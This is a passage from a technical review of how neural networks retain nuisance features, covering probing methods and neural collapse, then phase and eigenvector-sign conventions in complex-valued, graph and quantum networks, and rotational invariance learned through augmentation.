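Ravichander and colleagues guarded against memorisation by the probe by testing it on sentences whose relevant words had not appeared in its training data. In the synthetic experiment, they also tried probes with one or two layers of 10 to 1,000 units each. All of them detected the random letter, and larger probes did not consistently score higher.

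*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* describes a disagreement over how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers want the simplest probe possible, so that its success reflects the representation. Others want the strongest available, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. They disagree partly because a simple probe tests decodability, while a strong probe comes closer to testing encoding.

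Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue for simple probes in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They trained networks to predict the next state of a physical simulation, then tested whether a linear probe could recover a physical quantity from the frozen activations in simulations with different physical parameters. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe's estimate of total internal energy had a correlation of 0.83 with the true value, compared with 0.32 for a linear regression on the raw input.

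That comparison is weaker than it looks. Internal energy in this simulation is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole domain, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. A linear probe with a single shared weight for pressure should therefore estimate the energy well from the raw input. But the raw-input regression fitted separate weights for every position, while the probe on the network used the same weights everywhere. This difference may explain much of the gap, so the baseline would need to use the same kind of probe to be informative.

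Internò and colleagues make a stronger case against changing the network while testing it. Some evaluations test whether a model encodes a quantity by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further. In simulated orbits, fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that vary over time, such as speed and radius, and rely on constants such as mass. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuning gave high accuracy even though the original network had failed to learn the dynamics. A test that changes the activations can therefore remove a feature the network had or add one it lacked.

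In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) use a passive probe that requires no fitting. The probe is a random direction, chosen before training and never changed. At each stage of training, they take the dot product of the activations with this direction and measure how well the result tracks some property of the input. Because the probe is fixed, any change in this measurement must come from the network. In a strict version, they first remove the part of the direction that the final linear readout uses, so the dot product has no direct effect on the output.

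The probes tracked how difficult each input would be for the fully trained network, which is not a nuisance feature in the usual sense. In a network that classified small photographs into 100 classes, a fitted linear probe's squared correlation with difficulty rose from 0.011 to 0.189 during training, while the average for 256 passive probes stayed at about 0.002. In a network that filled in the missing centre of a photograph, the average for the strict probes rose from 0.0007 to 0.0086. Information about difficulty had therefore become more accessible in directions that the final readout ignores.

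Values this small are expected. In a 192-unit layer, like those in these two networks, if activations vary equally in all directions, a random direction has an average squared correlation of 1/192, about 0.005, with a feature that another direction encodes perfectly. Passive probes rule out memorisation but are insensitive, so a low value is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

### Structure inside collapsed classes

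In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, which appears when an image classifier continues to train after it classifies every training example correctly. In the layer just before the readout, the activations of all the training examples in a class converge to a single point, and the points for the different classes end up equally far apart. Complete collapse would leave only the label of each training example in that layer, with no separate information about nuisance features.

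Researchers measure collapse by the ratio of the scatter of activations within each class to the distances between the class averages, which falls towards zero. But classes can still contain structure when this ratio is close to zero. Suppose two class averages lie 10 units apart, and each class contains two subgroups 0.1 apart, with a scatter of 0.01 around each. The subgroups account for about 0.01% of the variance, so the classes look like points. Yet the subgroups are ten standard deviations apart, and a probe could separate them almost perfectly.

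In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found this kind of structure in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. They then trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five merged labels, which did not distinguish between the two classes in a pair.

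The last-layer activations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To recover these smaller clusters automatically, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together, and divided each merged class into two clusters. They then trained a linear probe to predict the resulting ten cluster labels from the original activations. On new photographs, the probe identified the original class with over 93% accuracy, close to that of the same architecture trained on all ten original labels.

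The procedure formed the clusters without the original labels, but it relied on knowing that each merged class contained two groups. Yang and colleagues also tried every way of matching clusters to class names and reported the best result. This shouldn't matter much, since meaningless clusters couldn't reach 93% accuracy under any matching.

Early in training with merged labels, the activations grouped by original class, and the merged groups formed only later. The original classes were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data, so stopping too early does not explain why they persisted. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels, the activations first formed ten clusters, and the random split appeared later.

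The structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. It was also weaker when the merged classes were similar. When ResNet-18 was trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed together but separate from buses and trains, and crabs remained mixed with lobsters. Random groupings of the same classes gave much clearer separation.

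The distinction between aeroplanes and dogs is not a pure nuisance, even though the merged label doesn't depend on it. Aeroplanes and dogs have little in common, so a network has to recognise both to give them the same label. The two hidden units of the |x| network are a similar case. The experiment shows that a feature that helps an earlier layer can survive after the labels no longer depend on it. A feature that never helps, such as a random letter in a string, is a different case.

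### Reconstructing a layer's input

Each probe so far tested for one named feature. Reconstructing as much of the input as possible gives a rough measure of everything a layer keeps. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) does this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. The method takes one patch from each of 40,000 images, records the layer's output at that position, and fits a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output. The score is R² on patches from another 8,000 images. A score of 0 means the decoder does no better than always predicting the average patch.

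Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² fell from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the nine networks. In the other two, it ended at 0.66 and 0.79. These values describe each layer's own input, which is the output of the layers before it, so an R² of 0.2 in the last layer does not mean that 20% of the photograph survives.

How much of a layer's input can be recovered depends on how redundant that input is, not on depth alone. Four layers in the same part of ResNet-50 each turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, yet their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Capturing 98% of the patches' variance took 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 times as many directions as there were outputs, so the layer with the most redundant input lost the least. The same ratio predicted recoverability in most of the networks.

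To find out what training contributes, the researchers replaced one layer's weights at a time with random ones and reconstructed the same patches. They did this for the nine networks and four others trained on smaller photographs. In 10 of the 13, the trained weights preserved slightly less on average than random weights. The average differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Many of these differences are small compared to how far R² falls with depth, which suggests that much of the loss comes from each layer's architecture and input.

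The net effect is small because training makes changes that partly cancel. A weight matrix responds to a set of directions, each with its own strength. Giving random weights the trained directions raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Giving them the trained strengths lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each trained unit was active. Training thus seems to align the filters with the informative parts of the input and then to discard some of what they pick up.

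The researchers also tested more flexible decoders. Wider decoders kept improving in layers with a real bottleneck, so the reported values are lower bounds. Flexible decoders fitted to randomly shuffled patches also reached an average R² of 0.11 to 0.12, although they had nothing to learn and should have scored about 0, and the researchers missed a quality threshold they had set in advance. They therefore used the linear decoder for the main results. The difference between trained and random weights had the same sign with either type of decoder in 18 of 20 cases, but the researchers treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

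How well the input can be reconstructed from a layer is a poor test of whether the layer encodes a particular nuisance feature. R² gives most weight to the parts of the input that vary most, so a layer could lose a faint feature without a noticeable drop in R², or fully encode it with an R² of 0.2.

### When a probe fails

Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment in which a feature seemed to disappear. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half contained a hard feature, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% (chance) to 100%.

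A linear probe on the last hidden layer could recover the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was useless. It could recover the hard feature reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network relied on it more, and the hard feature became more difficult to recover from the hidden layer. The network already favoured the easy feature when it agreed with the label 80% of the time, although the hard feature was still more predictive.

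A linear probe may be too weak to find an XOR, so Hermann and Lampinen also tried probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better, although individual input digits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy. If a probe reads each of two digits correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets their XOR right when both readings are correct or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A moderate loss of accuracy on individual digits can therefore cause a much larger loss on a feature that combines them.

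Nuisance features differ in how easily they can be read from an untrained network. An object's colour is already easy to read from random filters, so it may survive training even if the network never needed it. A complicated relation between several parts of the input is unlikely to be easy to read without training that makes it so. The common finding that networks keep nuisance features is based mostly on simple features.

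Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one for determining what a network relies on. This holds only if the probe can read everything that the later layers can. Those layers are non-linear and may combine activations in ways that a linear probe cannot, so a failed probe is much better evidence at the final linear readout than in an early layer. Even there, the output may depend on a feature without revealing it, as in the network with readout weights (1, 0.8).

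### Why variance is a poor guide

A feature can explain nearly all of a layer's variance and have no effect on the output, so variance explained is not a reliable measure of importance. Suppose that one hidden unit equals 10s and another equals 0.1t, where s is a nuisance and t is the label, and each is either 1 or −1 at random. The nuisance then accounts for 99.99% of the variance, but with readout weights (0, 10), the output is exactly t.

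Trained networks can show a milder version of this mismatch. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, even on new strings, so both features were equally necessary. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained.

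In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss a network of this kind in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clean clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. Someone who looked only at that plot would conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

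According to the 2024 experiments, the gap has at least two causes. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to account for more of the layer's variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a hard feature through several intermediate steps, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of the feature's four digits.

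This bias also affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis, a common method, compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both. By this measure, a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature is very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Two networks can therefore look alike because they share a simple nuisance feature, even if they otherwise compute different things.

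The same caution applies to the share of variance due to rotation in the handwritten-digit networks described earlier. It measures how much rotation affects the activations but does not show how much the output changes when a digit rotates.

### A protocol for probing

These experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to claim that a hidden layer encodes a nuisance feature:

1. Name the feature, the layer and the type of probe before looking at the results. "A linear probe recovers background from layer 8" is a claim that others can check.
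2. Give the probe data in which the feature is independent of the label, as Hermann and Lampinen did. Otherwise the probe may read the label and infer the feature from it.
3. Keep the network's weights frozen, and test the probe on examples it could not have memorised. For text, this can mean holding out whole words as well as sentences.
4. Fit the same type of probe to the raw input and to an untrained network with the same architecture, and report these scores beside chance. For a model that went through earlier training, probe the earlier version too.
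5. If the claim is about the effect of a particular task, train another copy of the network on data in which the feature cannot help, and compare the two.
6. Fit the probe to random labels, and repeat the main test with smaller and larger probes and with several training runs.
7. If the probe fails, report which types of probe failed and how much data they had. A reconstruction of the input or a search like SIPIT may still recover the feature.
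8. Report decoding accuracy and variance explained separately, and treat neither as evidence that the network uses the feature. That claim needs an intervention on the activations.

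## Phase and sign conventions that networks do not discard

The global phase of a quantum state and the sign of an eigenvector are choices of notation, whereas colour, texture and tense are properties of the things that a network's inputs describe. Changing the phase or sign is therefore a passive symmetry, and the label cannot depend on it. Trained networks still respond to such changes unless the architecture, preprocessing or training data prevents it, and each of these remedies fails in some cases.

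### What counts as a convention

A complex number has a size and an angle, called its phase. Multiplying it by exp(iθ) adds θ to the phase and leaves the size unchanged. A quantum state is a list ψ of complex numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared sizes add up to 1. The predicted average result of a measurement is ψ†Oψ, where the matrix O represents the measured quantity and ψ† is ψ written as a row with the sign of every phase flipped. Multiplying ψ by exp(iθ) adds the same angle θ, called the global phase, to the phase of every amplitude. It also multiplies ψ† by exp(−iθ), so the two factors cancel in ψ†Oψ. The two lists therefore give the same predictions for every measurement and describe the same physical state.

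Phase differences within the list are physical. The states (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have amplitudes of the same size, but the right measurement distinguishes them every time. In the wavefunction A(x)exp(ikx + iθ) of a particle spread over positions x, the global phase θ is arbitrary, but k, the rate at which the phase changes with position, determines the particle's momentum.

A radio receiver compares the incoming wave with its own oscillator and records each sample as a complex number. If the oscillator starts at a different point in its cycle, every sample rotates by the same angle, called the carrier phase. This angle is a nuisance feature for a network that identifies the type of signal, because the type doesn't depend on it, but it can matter for decoding the message. The simplest kind of phase-shift keying, for example, sends each bit as one of two opposite phases, so a rotation of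 180 degrees flips every bit.

The sign of a real eigenvector is arbitrary in the same way as the phase of a complex one, since 1 and −1 are the only real numbers of size one. Again, only the overall sign is arbitrary. Changing the sign of just the second component turns (1, 1) into (1, −1), which points in a different direction.

A network that ignored the Fourier phase of an image would lose most of the picture's content, so this phase is not just a convention. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of striped patterns, each with a strength and a phase. The phase determines where the pattern's bright stripes fall, and edges appear where many patterns line up. Randomising the phases makes the objects unrecognisable, even though every pattern keeps its strength.

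### Complex-valued layers pass the phase on

Linear layers in complex-valued networks preserve a phase shift in the input rather than removing it. Such a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W of complex weights. Since W(exp(iθ)z) = exp(iθ)Wz, rotating the input by θ rotates the output by θ too. This property is called equivariance.

Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, proves that this is exactly what separates complex multiplication from an ordinary real layer. Write z = x + iy as the pair (x, y). A real layer can send it to (px + qy, rx + sy) for any four weights. Now require that a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), has the same effect before the layer as after it:

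- Turning first gives (qx − py, sx − ry).
- Turning afterwards gives (−rx − sy, px + qy).

These agree for every input only if s = p and r = −q, and the layer is then multiplication by the complex number p + ir. A complex layer is therefore a real layer with half as many free parameters, and it does not remove the phase.

The rest of the network usually breaks even the equivariance. A common activation function applies a ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts. It sends 1 to 1 and −1 to 0, but an equivariant function that sends 1 to 1 must send −1 to −1. Adding a fixed bias also breaks equivariance. For example, adding 1 turns 1 into 2 but turns −1 into 0 instead of −2. The phase can then affect the output in ways that are hard to predict.

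Other choices would preserve the structure. The modReLU activation function shrinks a complex number according to its magnitude and keeps its phase. A network made only of such parts, without biases, stays equivariant up to the last layer, where taking magnitudes makes the output invariant. Taking magnitudes at the input would also make the output invariant, but it would destroy the physical phase differences along with the arbitrary global phase. Multiplying one input by the complex conjugate of another cancels their shared phase and keeps the phase difference between them.

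### How accuracy changes when the phase shifts

Kumar tested small networks on simulated radio signals and wavefunctions. In the first task, the network had to classify phase-shift-keyed signals by modulation type. In the second, it had to identify which of five kinds of potential (the energy landscape around the particle) each wavefunction had evolved under for a short time. The table gives accuracy for a complex-valued network and for real-valued networks that received both parts of each number, only the phases, or only the sizes. Guessing would score about 0.333 on the signals and 0.20 on the wavefunctions.

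| Test | Complex | Real, both parts | Phase only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals, usual phase | 0.821 | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.333 |
| Signals, unseen fixed rotation | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.262 | 0.328 |
| Signals, rotation augmentation | 0.654 | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.333 |
| Wavefunctions, usual phase | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.405 | 0.331 |
| Wavefunctions, global phase shift | 0.323 | 0.382 | 0.374 | 0.331 |
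| Wavefunctions, phase augmentation | 0.395 | 0.392 | 0.362 | 0.331 |

One fixed rotation of the signals reduced the complex-valued network's accuracy to below chance, and did the same to the two real-valued networks that received phase information. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about a third, so the rotation probably pushed these networks towards particular wrong answers. Augmenting the training data with random rotations recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost by the complex-valued network.

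The network that received only magnitudes scored best under the unseen rotation, but only because it had learned nothing that the rotation could disrupt. All phase-shift-keyed symbols have the same magnitude, so its invariance was trivial.

On the wavefunctions, the phase shift left the complex network slightly less accurate than the network that had never received phases. Augmentation recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. These results are weaker evidence than the signal results, since Kumar presents the experiment as a pilot. It used three training runs, 128 examples per class and only 140 training steps, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. Another real-valued network, which received sizes and phases as separate inputs, went from 0.418 to 0.428 under the shift, although nothing in its design made it invariant.

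A third experiment shows that networks are not always sensitive to phase. The inputs were simulated brain waves from four channels, and the label was the time lag between channels, expressed as a phase difference. Shifting the reference phase lowered the complex network's accuracy only from 0.926 to 0.920. This may be because an oscillating signal passes through many phases over time, so the training data already contained the variation that augmentation would otherwise add. Kumar did not test this explanation.

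Comparisons between columns need more caution than comparisons between rows. On recorded radio signals, Kumar's complex network beat the best real network by 22.94 percentage points when both used the training settings that suited the complex one, but by only 2.46 points when each used its own best settings. Most of the larger gap came from a high learning rate that had disabled some of the real networks. Tuning may also explain part of the complex network's lead on the simulated signals, but the complex network's own fall from 0.821 to 0.252 is too large to be explained by tuning.

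#### What the scores imply about hidden layers

Kumar measured accuracy but did not decode the phase from hidden layers. The drops in accuracy still rule out representation invariance, which would have kept the outputs the same. The activations must have changed at every layer that separates the input from the output, but the drops don't show how well a probe could read the phase from those changes.

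A probe for a convention also needs a reference, because a single quantum state has no true global phase and a single eigenvector has no true sign. The probe can predict a property of the numbers as written, such as the phase of the state's first amplitude or the sign of the eigenvector's first entry. This is a better target than a known angle by which the experimenter has rotated each input. If the original inputs already had random global phases, the rotated inputs would contain no information about that angle, so no probe could recover it.

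### Eigenvector signs in graph networks

Networks that process graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, often take as input the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix defined by the graph's connections. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and a node's numbers together act as coordinates for its position in the graph. The software that computes the eigenvectors returns each one with an arbitrary sign, so a set of k eigenvectors has 2^k equally valid versions, or 65,536 for 16 eigenvectors.

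A popular remedy is to flip the signs at random during training, so that the network learns to ignore them. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, proposed an architecture called SignNet that is invariant from the start. It passes each eigenvector v and its negative through the same network φ and adds the results:

φ(v) + φ(−v).

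Reversing the sign of v swaps the two terms in φ(v) + φ(−v), so the sum stays the same. For a single eigenvector, this sum can represent any continuous function h with h(v) = h(−v), by setting φ = h/2. A second network ρ then combines the sums for all k eigenvectors.

With φ(x) = max(x, 0), the sum is the |x| network, except that SignNet fixes the two readout weights to be equal instead of having to learn this. The two separate terms still encode the sign.

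Lim and colleagues compared several methods on ZINC, a dataset of molecules for which a network predicts a chemical property. The scores below are average errors (lower is better) for one type of graph network using eight eigenvectors.

| Treatment of the eigenvectors | Error |
|---|---|
| No eigenvectors | 0.252 |
| Random sign flips | 0.198 |
| Absolute value of every entry | 0.204 |
| A simple standard sign | 0.298 |
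| φ(v) alone, without φ(−v) | 0.148 |
| SignNet | 0.121 |

Sign invariance explains only part of SignNet's advantage. Removing φ(−v) makes the network sensitive to sign again, yet its error is still well below that of random flipping, and about two thirds of the total improvement from 0.198 to 0.121 remains. Lim and colleagues point out that φ processes one eigenvector at a time, so it has to handle two signs instead of 256 combinations.

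Random flipping did not always help. With one other type of graph network, the error was 0.132, compared with 0.133 without eigenvectors, and with another, flipping raised it from 0.170 to 0.178. In a task where a network had to reproduce the colours on the surface of a model cat from 1,023 eigenvectors, flipping lowered the reconstruction quality from 34.25 to 23.15 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 13 times larger. With a single surface, the eigenvectors can be computed once and their signs never need to change, so flipping forced the network to learn an invariance that the task did not require. SignNet scored 34.91 decibels, slightly better than the original method.

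### Choosing a standard sign

Canonicalisation avoids both the extra branch and the flipping by choosing one of v and −v before training. The poor result for a simple standard sign shows that the rule matters. Ma, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Laplacian Canonization*, developed a more careful rule that does not depend on the order in which someone lists the nodes. Apart from an adjustable constant, it works as follows:

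1. Group the entries of the eigenvector by absolute value, starting with the largest.
2. Add up the entries in each group until a group has a sum other than zero.
3. Reverse the eigenvector if that sum is negative.

In the vector (3, −3, 2), whose length we ignore, the first group (3 and −3) sums to zero and the second (2) sums to 2, so we leave the vector as it is. In (−3, 3, −2), the first group also sums to zero but the second sums to −2, so we reverse the vector and get (3, −3, 2).

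With this rule and the same type of graph network, the error on ZINC was 0.120, compared with 0.121 for SignNet and 0.202 for random flips. The method was also faster than SignNet because it did not have to run φ twice. On a much larger set of molecules, preprocessing and training took 64.7 hours, compared with 108.8 for SignNet. But when Ma and colleagues removed only the standard sign from their method, the error rose to just 0.131. Most of the advantage over random flipping must therefore come from other parts of the method, as it did for SignNet.

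#### Vectors with no standard sign

For some eigenvectors the rule finds no group with a non-zero sum. The simplest example is (1, −1), which arises for two identical nodes joined by an edge. Suppose its standard form were (1, −1). Listing the nodes in the opposite order turns the vector into (−1, 1), so its standard form should become (−1, 1) too. But (−1, 1) is also the negative of the original vector, and a vector and its negative should have the same standard form, which here is (1, −1). No rule can satisfy both requirements. The same conflict arises whenever reordering a vector's entries gives its negative, and Ma and colleagues prove that these are the only cases. Such vectors make up between 2.2% and 3.0% of the eigenvectors in three collections of molecules.

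Repeated eigenvalues add another ambiguity. If two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, any rotation of the pair within their plane gives an equally valid pair. Lim and colleagues found at least one repeated eigenvalue in 64% of the ZINC molecules. Their solution, BasisNet, puts the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue in the columns of a matrix V and uses VVᵀ as input, which is the same for every valid choice. For a single eigenvector, vvᵀ removes the overall sign but keeps the relative signs, and ψψ† does the same for the phases of a quantum state. The drawback is that the input grows from n numbers to n².

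SignNet does not have to choose a sign, but vectors without a standard form still limit it. It must give (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the same output because they differ only in sign. Swapping the two nodes also turns one vector into the other, and this must swap the nodes' outputs. Both nodes must therefore receive the same value. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this discards information when there are several eigenvectors. In (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, the first two nodes have equal entries in the first vector and opposite entries in the second, whatever signs the software returned. SignNet loses this fact because it processes each vector separately and gives all four nodes the same value in both. Because of such losses, SignNet cannot tell some different graphs apart.

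#### Standard forms that jump

Even where a standard sign exists, it can be unstable. The rule "make the entry with the largest absolute value positive" turns (0.70, −0.71) into (−0.70, 0.71) but leaves (0.71, −0.70) alone, so two nearly identical eigenvectors get nearly opposite standard forms. A small change to the graph could cause such a jump.

Any rule that chooses either v or −v as the standard form must have a jump somewhere if the vectors have two or more entries. Suppose a rule keeps v as it is, and v then turns gradually through 180 degrees until it becomes −v. The rule must give −v the same standard form as v, so it has to reverse −v. At some point during the turn, the rule switches from keeping the vector to reversing it, which makes the standard form jump. SignNet's sum has no such jump as long as φ is continuous.

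### Removing the phase of a quantum program

A quantum program multiplies a state by a unitary matrix U, a complex matrix that preserves total probability. Since exp(iθ)U changes only the state's global phase, it is the same program. Weiden, Kalloor and colleagues (2025), in *Making Neural Networks More Suitable for Approximate Clifford+T Circuit Synthesis*, trained networks to help build a given U out of a small set of basic operations, called gates. They removed the global phase before U reached the network:

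1. Square every entry of U and take the average. The average of the unsquared entries can be zero even for ordinary programs.
2. Take the phase of this average and halve it.
3. Multiply U by a number of size one with the opposite phase.
4. Find the first entry of largest size in the top row. If its real part is not positive, multiply the whole matrix by −1.

Multiplying U by exp(iθ) multiplies the average in step 1 by exp(2iθ). Halving the average's phase therefore recovers θ, and step 3 cancels it. Halving leaves the sign of the matrix ambiguous, because angles that differ by 360 degrees are the same but their halves differ by 180 degrees. Step 4 chooses the sign.

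For example, the T gate has diagonal entries with phases of 0 and 45 degrees, and zeros elsewhere. Squaring doubles the phases to 0 and 90, and their average has a phase of 45. Half of that is 22.5, so step 3 leaves phases of −22.5 and 22.5 degrees. The first entry has a positive real part, so the procedure ends there.

Rotating the gate by 90 degrees gives phases of 90 and 135. The squares have phases of 180 and 270, and their average has a phase of 225. Subtracting half of 225 from the gate's phases gives −22.5 and 22.5 again. If the software returns the average's phase as −135 instead of 225, step 3 gives 157.5 and 202.5, and step 4 rotates both by 180 degrees to the same standard form.

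The rule fails for the S gate, whose diagonal entries are 1 and i. Their squares are 1 and −1, so the average is zero and has no phase. The standard form jumps near this gate. Its phases are near −45 and 45 degrees if the second entry's phase is slightly below 90 degrees, but near 45 and 135 degrees if that phase is slightly above 90. Two almost identical programs therefore reach the network with phases that differ by 90 degrees, which is the kind of variation the procedure was meant to remove.

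Weiden and colleagues trained two networks to recognise gates under different global phases. The networks were identical except that one had a phase-removing step, and only that one was always right at every phase shift. The gate set included S, so the software or the network must have handled the undefined case somehow. The network without the step caught up when the researchers made both networks larger, which suggests that its smaller version lacked the capacity to learn both the task and the invariance.

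The benefit also depended on the problem's difficulty. Networks learned to build circuits for programs on one quantum bit about equally well with and without phase removal, but for programs on three quantum bits, phase removal gave better results after enough training. In a separate task, matching each U to one of 20 circuit templates, combining phase removal with two other modifications brought no improvement.

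### When preprocessing puts the label into the phase

A model that ignores global phase perfectly can fail when the task depends on that phase. *Quantum Neural Network Classifiers* (Li, Lu and Deng, 2022) describes a classifier that runs on a quantum computer. It scales a list of input measurements to length one and uses them as the amplitudes of a quantum state ψ. Adjustable gates, with combined matrix V, then transform the state, and measuring an observable O gives the output ψ†V†OVψ. A global phase in ψ cancels for every V, so training cannot make the classifier respond to it.

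The problem appears after standardisation, a routine step that shifts and rescales each measurement to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose one class lies around (1, 1) and the other around (3, 3). Standardisation moves them to (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The classes now differ only by a factor of −1, a global phase of 180 degrees, so the phase-invariant classifier gives the same output for both. The invariance f(gx) = f(x) still holds, but the labels no longer satisfy y(gx) = y(x), because preprocessing has placed two differently labelled inputs in the same orbit.

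This example would still fail without standardisation. The classifier ignores overall size as well as overall phase, and (1, 1) and (3, 3) become the same vector when scaled to length one.

Li and colleagues solve the problem by appending ones to every input, so (−1, −1) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). The added ones are a fixed reference, which turns the global phase difference into a relative one that a measurement can detect. They encountered the problem on a breast-cancer data set with ten measurements per case, such as tumour radius and texture. Standardisation alone gave poor results, and adding the ones raised accuracy to over 95%.

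One can check for this problem before training by scaling two typical inputs from different classes to length one and taking the absolute value of their dot product. For real-valued data, a result of 1 means the classifier cannot separate the two inputs, and 0 means a suitable measurement can separate them perfectly. The example scores 1 both before and after standardisation. Appending two ones to the raw data lowers the score only to 0.89, but appending them after standardisation lowers it to 0.

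## Rotational symmetry learned from augmented data

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into a network's architecture. An unconstrained network, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, can instead learn it from randomly rotated examples, but usually only approximately.

### What augmentation minimises

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. With augmentation, each example contributes its average loss over its orbit:

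(1/n) Σᵢ E_g[ℓ(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)],

where ℓ is the loss, n is the number of examples and E_g is the average over all transformations g. In practice, training estimates this average from a few random transformations at a time. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, stress that minimising this quantity is a different aim from finding an invariant function.

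The squared loss shows the difference clearly. For one input x with label y, let m be the network's average output over the orbit. Then

E_g[(f(gx) − y)²] = (m − y)² + E_g[(f(gx) − m)²].

The loss is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output over the orbit, and training can reduce either term. Suppose the correct energy is 10. An invariant network that outputs 11 in every orientation has a loss of 1, and so does a network that outputs 11 in half the orientations and 9 in the other half, even though it isn't invariant.

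A loss of exactly zero would force the output to be constant on the orbit of every training example, but a flexible network's output could still vary on the orbits of other inputs. Lyle and colleagues showed experimentally that the invariance a network had learned through augmentation broke down on inputs from outside the training distribution.

Augmentation does force invariance in one simple setting. Lyle and colleagues consider a linear model f(x) = w·x with a convex loss, transformations that act linearly on the inputs, and inputs that span the whole space. The reasoning is short if the loss is strictly convex, as the squared loss is:

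1. Define the averaged model f°(x) = E_g[f(gx)]. It is invariant, because every input in an orbit leads to the same average.
2. The loss of an average output is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). So f° has a lower augmented loss than f, unless f is already constant on the training orbits.
3. The averaged model is also linear, so training could have chosen it. The best linear model must therefore be constant on the training orbits.
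4. If the training inputs span the space, a linear model that is constant on their orbits is constant on every orbit.

A linear image classifier trained on each image rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees learns the same weight for any four pixels that these rotations map onto one another.

The third step usually fails for neural networks. Averaging a network's outputs over all transformations of its input generally gives a function that a single copy of the network cannot represent, so the network may be unable to represent any invariant function that is equally accurate. One can instead run the network on every transformed input and average the outputs directly. Lyle and colleagues show that this never increases the expected loss if the loss is convex and the data distribution is itself symmetric. The average is exactly invariant if it covers the whole group, but the computation grows with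 the number of transformations, and a continuous group such as the rotations has infinitely many.

### Augmentation, a penalty and shared weights

A network can classify every rotated image correctly without processing the rotations the same way. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, tested this on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. They left out the 9s, which look like upside-down 6s, and trained three small networks on 10,000 images with augmentation.

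One network used augmentation alone. Another shared its first-layer weights across the four rotations and pooled the results, which makes the output exactly invariant. The third added a penalty of ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖² to its loss, where f gives the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy | Change in class scores | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
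| Shared weights | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation alone | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. The last column compares the maps for different rotations of the same digit, after rotating the maps back to the same orientation. A value of 1 means that the maps, as vectors, point in the same direction.

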